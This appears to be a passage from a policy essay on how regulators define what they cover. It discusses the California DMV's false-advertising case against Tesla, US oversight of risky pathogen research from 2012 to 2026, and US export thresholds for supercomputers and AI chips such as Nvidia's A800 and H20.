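The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so it would not take effect, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began.

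The phrase "designed to be able to" could also have served as evidence in a permit case, because it publicly states design intent and describes trips that a Level 2 feature could not make. The advertising case, however, depended on the cars not yet being able to do what buyers might expect from the description. A company can mislead buyers about the car it is selling even if it sincerely intends to build a driverless one. The DMV's case therefore required that the cars not be autonomous, which was also Tesla's reason for not having permits for them.

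Another California law, section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car can drive itself. According to CalBike, a cycling advocacy group, they must also give buyers a clear notice of the feature's functions and limits at sale or when they update the software. Under this law and the permit rules, a company can avoid testing permits by calling its feature Level 2, but it must then be careful about what it promises customers. To describe a driverless future more freely, it would have to call the feature Level 4 and get a permit to test it. Koopman had described much the same choice under federal law.

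Tesla kept the Level 2 classification and changed its marketing. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla replaced "Autopilot" with "Traffic Aware Cruise Control" and began to use "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" consistently, a label it had introduced more than two years earlier. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that in January Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. At about the same time, Tesla replaced FSD's $8,000 purchase price with a $99 monthly subscription. On 17 February the DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

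Tesla could comply with this remedy by changing the label, without changing how the software drove or who supervised it. That is the right remedy when the offence is a misleading label. Under a permit law, however, a company could escape regulation by making the same change.

Tesla challenged the decision in Los Angeles County Superior Court in a filing dated 13 February, before the DMV made its announcement (case number 26STCP00629, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla asked the court to cancel the order and called it "deeply flawed". The DMV said it would defend the decision. A department representative complained that Tesla had "agreed to stop this practice, and now they're challenging it anyway" (*Tesla sues Calif. DMV after agency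 called its autopilot deceptive marketing*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the challenge by early December 2026.

### The buyers' class action

Tesla customers had also sued the company in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the court's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), the lead plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, accused Tesla of misleading statements about its cars' self-driving capability and sued under three California consumer protection laws and for fraud and negligence. On 18 August 2025, Judge Rita Lin certified limited classes, which allowed thousands of California buyers to pursue their claims together.

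To certify a class, Lin had to find that the buyers had probably seen the same claim. She relied on a statement on Tesla's website that cars sold from October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, highlights Lin's point that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising. It reaches buyers through its website, events and social media, including Musk's personal Twitter account.

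A federal appeals court threw out the class certification on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the hardware statement, because too much depended on what each buyer had seen before the purchase. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. The case is still pending, but for now the buyers cannot proceed as a class.

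This lawsuit and the DMV's advertising case both concern whether Tesla's statements misled buyers, not whether a Tesla needs an autonomous vehicle permit. If Tesla lost both, it might owe money or have to change its advertising, but City Streets would not become a Level 4 feature. The DMV could still investigate whether Tesla was testing such a feature even if the company won both cases. The cases are useful to a permit regulator mainly for the evidence they bring out, such as engineering plans and internal discussions of what Tesla meant to build.

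### Design intent in the 2026 regulations

The DMV's new rules make that evidence easier to use, but they still rest on design intent. The department announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules add a design goal to the definition of an autonomous vehicle. They also define an automated driving system as hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task or "are designed to" do so. This definition applies "with or without a driver" in the driver's seat.

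The DMV now has more reason to look beyond a manufacturer's own classification. California DMV explains that it listed examples of other evidence in the definition so that companies would know what it might rely on. Musk's interviews and Tesla's presentations to investors would qualify. CalBike reports that Tesla tells shareholders it plans to run a robotaxi business "eventually", while telling customers on its product page that the features "currently enabled" do not make the car autonomous. Under the new wording, the DMV could ask whether the supervised software is an early version of the robotaxi software. If it is, Tesla would have trouble arguing that the software was not designed with the goal of reaching Level 4.

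Tesla would still have a defence, because the definition kept its capability requirement. The DMV's December 2025 statement that Tesla's cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles would support that defence. To require permits for the same software, the department would have to explain why it treated a car as incapable of autonomous driving when regulating advertising but capable of it when regulating testing. Smith's distinction between driving unmonitored and doing so safely might explain this, but the department had relied on safe performance when it classified FSD as Level 2.

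The new rules also make a permit less burdensome by ending the disengagement reports, which legal experts suspected Uber of trying to avoid. The DMV dropped them because it found that they gave little useful information about safety. Companies now report only the times a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. They no longer report precautionary takeovers, so they have less reason to fear that cautious test drivers will make their technology look bad.

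California's 2026 definition of the levels refers only to the 2021 edition of J3016, whereas the earlier deployment rules referred to that edition "as may be revised". The definition is already out of date in one sense, because SAE International published a new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in September 2026, five months after the DMV adopted California's definition. The new edition has new short descriptions of the levels and describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed that needs "continual driver supervision". The roles of the driver and the system still depend on the system's design and not necessarily on how either performs. Because California named a fixed edition, a private standards body cannot change the reach of its law, but the DMV will have to amend the rules to use SAE's later corrections.

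## United States rules on dangerous pathogen research, 2012 to 2026

Agencies that fund research on viruses and bacteria approve a project before anyone knows what it will produce, much as California's regulators had to classify cars whose makers were still building the ability named in the law. Since 2012 the US government has mostly handled this by having researchers and funders predict the result.

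Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. A study of why a vaccine fails, for example, could help the manufacturer improve it or help an attacker get around it. Gain-of-function research is a looser term. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* applies it to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, including uncontroversial changes such as altering bacteria to make insulin. Government policy focuses on the small part of this work that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

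### Fifteen agents and seven outcomes

The US government issued its first policy on dangerous pathogen research in March 2012, during an international argument over a bird flu virus that scientists had made transmissible through the air between mammals. The policy defined research of concern as work that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide" knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office.

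That sentence alone could have covered a great deal of biology, so the policy applied only to projects that also met two narrower conditions. A project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and one of seven listed kinds of outcome, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

A companion policy in 2014 made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying these projects. Researchers had to tell their institution about possible cases, and the institution had to evaluate them and report to the government or risk losing federal money. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found that only a handful met the criteria. A White House science official defended the new arrangement by saying that scientists know their own research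 best, but scientists also want the grant, which gives them a reason to predict a harmless result.

The viruses that cause SARS and MERS were not on the list, although each had already killed hundreds of people. ASPR acknowledges that research outside the list may also be of concern. Institutions could choose to review it, but without federal oversight.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied to projects "reasonably anticipated" to make those viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route.

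### "Reasonably anticipated" as a forecast

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" requires the researcher, and then the funder, to predict what the research will produce. This differs from a test of intent because the researcher's aim does not determine whether the research is covered. A study meant only to explain how a virus enters cells is covered if informed colleagues would expect it to produce a more dangerous virus. The standard also differs from a test of demonstrated capability because the pathogen does not exist when the funder decides.

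A forecast lets the government act before the risk arises, but the outcome does not show whether the forecast was reasonable. A researcher can have good reason to expect nothing dangerous and still get a dangerous result, or predict carelessly and happen to be right. To show that someone misapplied the definition, an official therefore has to reconstruct what experts would have expected at the time.

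The early policies covered research that was "reasonably anticipated" to have certain outcomes, but they did not say how likely an outcome had to be. One reviewer could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and another as "a real possibility", so they could disagree about a project even if they agreed on all the science. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the health department develop a standard for the phrase.

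### The 2017 guidance and its exclusions

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted new rules based on White House guidance from January of that year. Biosecurity specialists Klotz and Koblentz describe the rules as the product of six years of debate over the bird flu experiments.

The guidance replaced the list of agents with a description of a type of pathogen. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be highly virulent, highly transmissible and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. A pathogen of this type counted as enhanced if it resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The department had to review any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such an enhanced pathogen before funding it.

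The definition excluded naturally occurring pathogens, however great their pandemic potential. It also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and activities associated with developing and producing vaccines. The last two exclusions depended on the purpose of the work rather than the pathogen's origin, so they brought intent back into a definition based on forecasts. They also gave researchers a reason to describe a doubtful project as surveillance or vaccine development.

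The requirement of high virulence soon looked too narrow, because Covid has a low fatality rate but caused enormous harm by spreading so widely. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that a federal advisory board wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. The definition had become outdated even after the list of names was removed, because its criteria still reflected the pandemics that officials had expected.

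### The EcoHealth Alliance coronavirus grant

A public dispute over one grant tested the forecast. From 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

In May 2016 NIH told EcoHealth that some of its planned work appeared to fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its starting virus was a bat relative of SARS that had never been shown to infect people. NIH accepted this in July, on the condition that EcoHealth stop and send NIH the data if any modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

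U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, criticises the committee behind this decision in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, which is based on emails the group obtained. The group says members discussed whether the project needed stricter scrutiny but then relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. NIH later said it had also considered the 2017 definition and found that it did not apply, because these bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans.

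In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress about an experiment in which mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. He called this "an unexpected result of the research" and said that EcoHealth had failed to report it immediately, as the grant required. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 progress report, and disputed that the result met the tenfold condition. NIH also said that the viruses in the grant were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic.

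By then the dispute had shifted to the meaning of "gain of function". In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that awarded the grant, had told the Senate that NIH had never funded such research at the Wuhan laboratory. Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. Fauci was using the government's narrow definition, which NIH staff had judged the work did not meet, while Paul was using the ordinary scientific meaning. Asked in 2024 whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, Tabak told a House committee that the answer depended on the definition. He said that NIH had funded it in the "generic" sense, but that such research was common and not regulated.

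NIH's forecast is easier to defend than its explanation. The 2017 definition depended on the pathogen that the work was expected to produce. The fact that the starting virus had not been shown to infect people supported the forecast but could not settle the question alone, especially in a project meant to find out which bat viruses could infect people. The critics, however, cannot infer from the sicker mice that NIH should have expected that result. The tenfold condition does not prove their case either, since a funder may guard against an outcome that it considers unlikely.

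The condition was a sensible addition because it tied a duty to something researchers could measure during the work. It failed because the two sides disagreed about what to measure and how quickly to report it, and nobody outside the project was checking. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and, in January 2025, barred it from federal awards for five years. The department based both decisions largely on late reporting and poor supervision of the Wuhan laboratory, which it could document without deciding what gain of function meant.

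### The three-part test of 2024

The White House issued a replacement in May 2024. It covered dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in one policy, with a three-part test for each. For the pandemic category, a project was covered if:

1. it involved, or was reasonably anticipated to result in, a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease;
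2. it was reasonably anticipated to have a listed outcome, such as greater transmissibility or virulence in humans, or did have one;
3. the resulting pathogen might seriously threaten public health, the health system or national security.

The test for dual-use research had the same structure but began with a list of agents, which was now much longer than the original 15. The list included all select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that laboratories need government permission to hold, and many other agents in the higher official risk groups. COGR, an association of research institutions, said that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review.

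The new policy also defined "reasonably anticipated" outcomes as those that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", excluding those that were technically possible but highly unlikely. Because the second condition included the words "did have one", a surprising result could now bring a project under review even if the original forecast had been reasonable. This would have simplified the EcoHealth dispute.

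Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy would put more studies through special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before.

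### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis grants

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covered work that could have significant societal consequences and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, closely modelled on those of 2012. It had no list of agents and did not mention what researchers could reasonably anticipate. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reported in July that the policies the order was meant to replace still governed research.

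NIH had to apply the order to thousands of existing projects. NIH (2025) told grant holders to search their own work for anything that met the definition and to finish by 30 June. It would accept no requests for exceptions. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed some that they judged not to be dangerous. NIH said the staff had made this assessment "inappropriately", in a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit every project that might qualify for a temporary pause.

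Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, reports that NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis (*TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions*). Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. In a later statement, the group cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. Resistance to treatment, one of the seven outcomes, is a standard subject of tuberculosis research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that the suspensions would hold back treatments and tests for infectious diseases.

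This conflict was partly about procedure. NIH's leaders wanted every possible case paused first and classified later, while the staff had combined the two steps. But the reviewers and the deputy director also disagreed about the tuberculosis studies after applying the same few lines of text to the same grants. A list of agents would have settled many of those cases in minutes, though not necessarily well.

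### Intent, result and forecast in the 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes. To meet the definition, the work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious losses to agricultural trade or a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

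The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

"Seeks" refers to the researcher's intent, "achieves" refers to the result, and "has a substantial risk of achieving" brings back the forecast that the 2025 order had left out. Research is therefore covered if the risk was substantial, even if the researcher denies wanting to make the agent more dangerous. It is also covered once the dangerous result has appeared, even if the forecast was reassuring.

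The table applies the 2024 and 2026 wordings to four imaginary projects. Both policies cover the agent in each project, and if it became more transmissible, the consequences would be serious enough to meet the policies' other conditions.

| Researcher's aim | Experts' forecast of greater transmissibility | Result | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent more transmissible | Highly unlikely | No change | Not covered | Prohibited |
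| Study something else | A substantial risk | No change | Covered, needs review | Prohibited |
| Study something else | Less than substantial, but not trivial | No change | Covered, needs review | Potential case, needs review |
| Study something else | Highly unlikely | More transmissible | Covered once the result appears | Prohibited once the result appears |

The third project belongs to a wider category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. Agencies can fund such work only after an independent federal body has reviewed it to ensure that it falls outside the prohibition. Before that review, the researcher and a committee at the institution must assess the work's risks and benefits and plan how to change the experiments to keep them outside the prohibition. The federal body should normally respond within 90 days, or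 within 30 for urgent national security work.

A project's category determines whether it is banned or only delayed, but the policy does not specify how large a "substantial risk" is. It defines "has the potential" in the words the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but neither category's definition uses that exact phrase. Elsewhere it tells researchers to halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research, which applies the idea of potential twice. It also states that the mitigation plan is not a way to allow potential cases to proceed, although the plan is part of the process for permitting them.

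Reviewers also have to judge a project's benefits. The 2012 list covered research that weakened a vaccine's protection only if the research had no clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 wording drops that condition, but a footnote says to weigh the value of work leading to medical countermeasures against its possible consequences. Two reviewers who agree on a vaccine project's risk could therefore still classify it differently.

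### Attestations, audits and penalties

The policy enforces this definition mainly through signed statements about whether a project meets it. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous and confirm the answer in writing. The institution attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher classified it correctly. The funding agency then checks for cases that both missed.

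A negative attestation, which states that the project is not covered, avoids months of review. The independent body may therefore select and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year at random. If *a* is the share audited and *n* the number of false attestations that a laboratory files, the chance that at least one is audited is:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

The policy lets the body audit up to 25% of negative attestations but sets no minimum, so the body could audit almost none and still comply. A laboratory that files one negative attestation a year for four years has a 68% chance of facing an audit if the body audits 25%, but only a 19% chance if it audits 5%. An audit also has to be thorough enough to find the problem. NIH alone makes thousands of new awards a year, so a quarter of the negative attestations might be more than one body could examine properly.

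Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government can treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a reason to check what their staff sign. New awards will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. That law covers reckless false claims as well as deliberate ones, a distinction that also matters in the 2026 bills to ban superintelligence.

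Attestation with random audits is a better defence against gaming than California had. Uber and Tesla only had to tell the DMV in writing that they needed no permit, and neither had to certify a classification that the state would audit at random. An attestation records what the researcher claimed, and when, before the result is known. An auditor can compare that claim with the research plan, earlier results and internal messages.

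Audits are less useful where the definition is unclear. A researcher who wrote "no substantial risk" can say that the words were open to interpretation, and the auditor may be able to offer only a different opinion. The policy partly avoids this problem by penalising a failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research, whether or not the researcher was dishonest. But that rule can punish an honest mistake, and it gives cautious researchers a reason to report almost everything as potentially dangerous. The review body would then spend its time on harmless work.

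A simpler way to avoid the rules is to use non-federal funding. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 over a study of a modified coronavirus, it said the rules did not apply because the work was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy narrows this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences money to report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous research funded by other sources. But it does not prohibit that research, and it only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation.

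### The exclusion of computational work

The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" work, including software and the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on such a design, if the agent would fall into one of the two categories.

This exclusion draws the line where a design becomes a physical organism. That line is fairly easy to apply and exempts a large field of harmless modelling. It also leaves a gap if the design itself is dangerous, because someone outside the federal funding system could obtain it and make the agent. The policy's definition of harmful consequences includes an "information hazard", harm that can follow from releasing knowledge, yet the policy excludes work that produces little besides knowledge.

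The White House has left the problem for later. Its science office will convene agencies to monitor research that combines biology and artificial intelligence, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) already describes the policy more broadly than its text does, telling staff that it applies to all life sciences research, including work "in silico" (by computer). The policy does require institutions to evaluate all their life sciences research, but its funding ban does not extend that far.

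### Objections to the wording and the government's replies

Scientists criticised the policy as vague within days of its release. ASM (2026) said the policy's definitions were broad, its penalties high and its distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". The society feared the policy would stop work needed to prepare for outbreaks. Its representative Allen Segal argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

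Lipsitch had campaigned for tighter controls, so his response is harder to dismiss as a defence of scientists' own interests. He said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that possible interpretations of the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

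ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as replacing "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". It says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research, and HHS promised continued support for vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

Having one policy instead of four means researchers no longer have to work out which applies, but the definition is no less subjective. The old lists objectively defined which agents were covered, whereas "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences" both require judgment. The assurance about vaccines is also weaker than the 2017 exclusion for vaccine development, because researchers still have to show that their project falls outside the prohibition.

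Agency guidance could remove some of the uncertainty, but agencies seem to have issued little of it. The policy gave them until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent review body and until 17 November to issue guidance and publish the list of foreign entities of concern. Another passage allowed 180 days for agency guidance, which would be mid-January 2027, also the deadline for institutions to form their own review committees.

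NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), repeated the definitions and kept projects already flagged as potential cases on hold until NIH's guidance was ready and the review body existed. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and described those projects as paused. NIH had meanwhile issued guidance on a separate policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA. By early December, no agency appears to have announced the review body, released its guidance or published the list of entities. Some researchers had therefore been waiting since mid-2025 to learn whether their work counted as dangerous, and the government had changed the definition during that time.

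### What a list misses and what a standard leaves open

In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes the main change in 2026 as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of research. UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents. A newly discovered virus is covered immediately, without having to be added to a list. Under the 2012 policy, the virus that causes Covid would have been outside federal dual-use oversight when it appeared, as SARS and MERS were.

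A list also leads to disputes about whether it covers close relatives of the pathogens it names. The 2014 pause named SARS, and EcoHealth argued that its work was exempt because it used a bat virus that was similar but not the same. Nothing suggests that EcoHealth chose the virus to avoid the rule, but someone else could. Longer lists reduce this problem but cover more harmless work, as the institutions complained in 2024.

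A risk-based standard closes these gaps by leaving the difficult decisions to the people who apply it. They can disagree in good faith, as NIH's reviewers and leaders did over tuberculosis, and an applicant can exploit the uncertainty with an optimistic forecast. The disagreement matters more when the penalty is severe, because a researcher can more easily accept a five-year funding ban for working on a named virus than for misjudging what counts as "substantial".

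The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, which helps keep it current, though four years is a long time if a new technique changes what counts as risky. The review does little to reduce disagreement. Agencies could address that by keeping the general standard and publishing examples of projects on each side of the line, updated more often than the policy. Publishing past decisions would also help. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recommended in January that HHS publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such research. The new policy requires the review body to report publicly on its recommendations every year, but the agencies have to appoint that body first.

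## Export limits on fast computers and AI chips

American export controls on computers have relied on numbers, whereas the pathogen rules now leave much of the definition to reviewers' judgment. Since the early 1990s, exporters have needed a licence to send a computer to certain countries if its calculated speed exceeds a published limit. This is an input basis, with speed as a proxy for military uses such as designing weapons and simulating nuclear tests. The controls also provide the longest record of what happens to a numerical threshold for computing hardware.

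### MTOPS and its revisions

The original measure was composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a machine's design using a government formula. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that this figure indicated a computer's raw performance, not how fast it would run a given application.

The dates and figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The limits from 1996 onward are those for "Tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia and India.

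| Year set or announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

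The government set the later limits by forecasting which computers would soon be on the market. In August 2000 it expected a 26,000 MTOPS machine to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO later found that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a system, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

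Congress required the president to justify each increase in the speed limit by describing the military uses of computers at the new speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 justification covered 22 of 172 known uses. By then the limit reflected which computers officials thought they could no longer keep from foreign buyers. That is a sensible consideration for an export rule, but it does not show which computers are dangerous.

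Other limits stayed in place because nobody revised them. In 2006, a separate anti-terrorism control still covered computers rated at 6 MTOPS or more, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor.

### Why the government replaced the measure

Raising the limit could not solve the problem of clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. GAO reported in 2000 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. None of the component computers needed a licence. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, so they were not a perfect substitute for a single fast machine.

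The formula had also stopped ranking computers correctly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that MTOPS overrated cheap commodity systems compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for defence. MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary processors had been designed to do quickly for video and sound, and this could overstate their scientific performance by a factor of two. Calculating MTOPS sometimes required confidential design details, and even with those details experts disagreed about the result.

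In April 2006 BIS adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate of arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75.

This formula mostly left out clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the example of a processor with a score of 0.00156. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of them, joined by Cray's own network, scores 1.6 and needs a licence. If a buyer puts equally fast processors into four-processor servers and connects the servers by ordinary Ethernet, the score is 0.00624, however many servers there are. BIS knew about this gap and said its limit took account of the commodity clusters China already had.

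The formula also gave a score of zero to any processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers. That made sense for weapons simulation, but AI developers later found that they could train models with much shorter numbers. An export limit on AI chips therefore needed another measure.

### The 2022 chip limits and Nvidia's A800

BIS introduced that measure in October 2022. Its rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

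Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a link speed of 400. It later made a similar change to its faster H100 and sold the result as the H800. Because the rule joined its conditions with "and", Nvidia had to change only one feature. It lowered the link speed, which affected its customers less than a lower processing score would have.

The rationale for the link limit was that training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave them idle. But engineers can reorganise the work to reduce the traffic between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, among the strongest openly available when it came out in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

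In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density addresses the old cluster problem. Without it, a company could sell several small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to join together. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0.

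| | A800 | 2022 limit | 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score (TPP) | 4,992 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 400 | 600 | None |
| Performance density | 6.0 | None | 5.92, if TPP is at least 1,600 |
| Licence needed for China? | | No, because both limits had to be met | Yes, because either is enough |

The 2023 rule also had a lower tier, which covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell outside the tier. The rule covered chips with a TPP below 4,800 only if they were "designed or marketed" for data centres, so even this hardware definition depended partly on intent.

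### Designing to a limit and defeating its purpose

Nvidia broke no law by selling the A800 or the H20. Manufacturers may sell chips that stay within a published limit, and a slower chip may be what the government wants them to sell. Evading a licence requirement is different. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia reportedly got around American licensing in the 1990s to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, after the United States had refused to approve such exports.

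A chip that complies with the rule may still defeat its purpose, depending on what capability the buyer loses. The A800 had two-thirds of the A100's link speed but the same arithmetic speed, so a buyer could still train large models on it. The 2022 rule had failed in that respect, and BIS was right to rewrite it. The H20 is harder to judge. Its processing score was only about 15% of the H100's, a serious drawback for training models. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which is especially useful for running a finished model. The H20 was therefore acceptable if the government wanted only to slow training in China, but a loophole if it also wanted to limit the use of AI there.

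In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". That threat discourages companies from designing chips to fall just under the limit, but it also removes some of the certainty that makes a numerical limit attractive. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence after all, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. Three months later the government said it would grant the licences.

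### Memory, model weights and the H200

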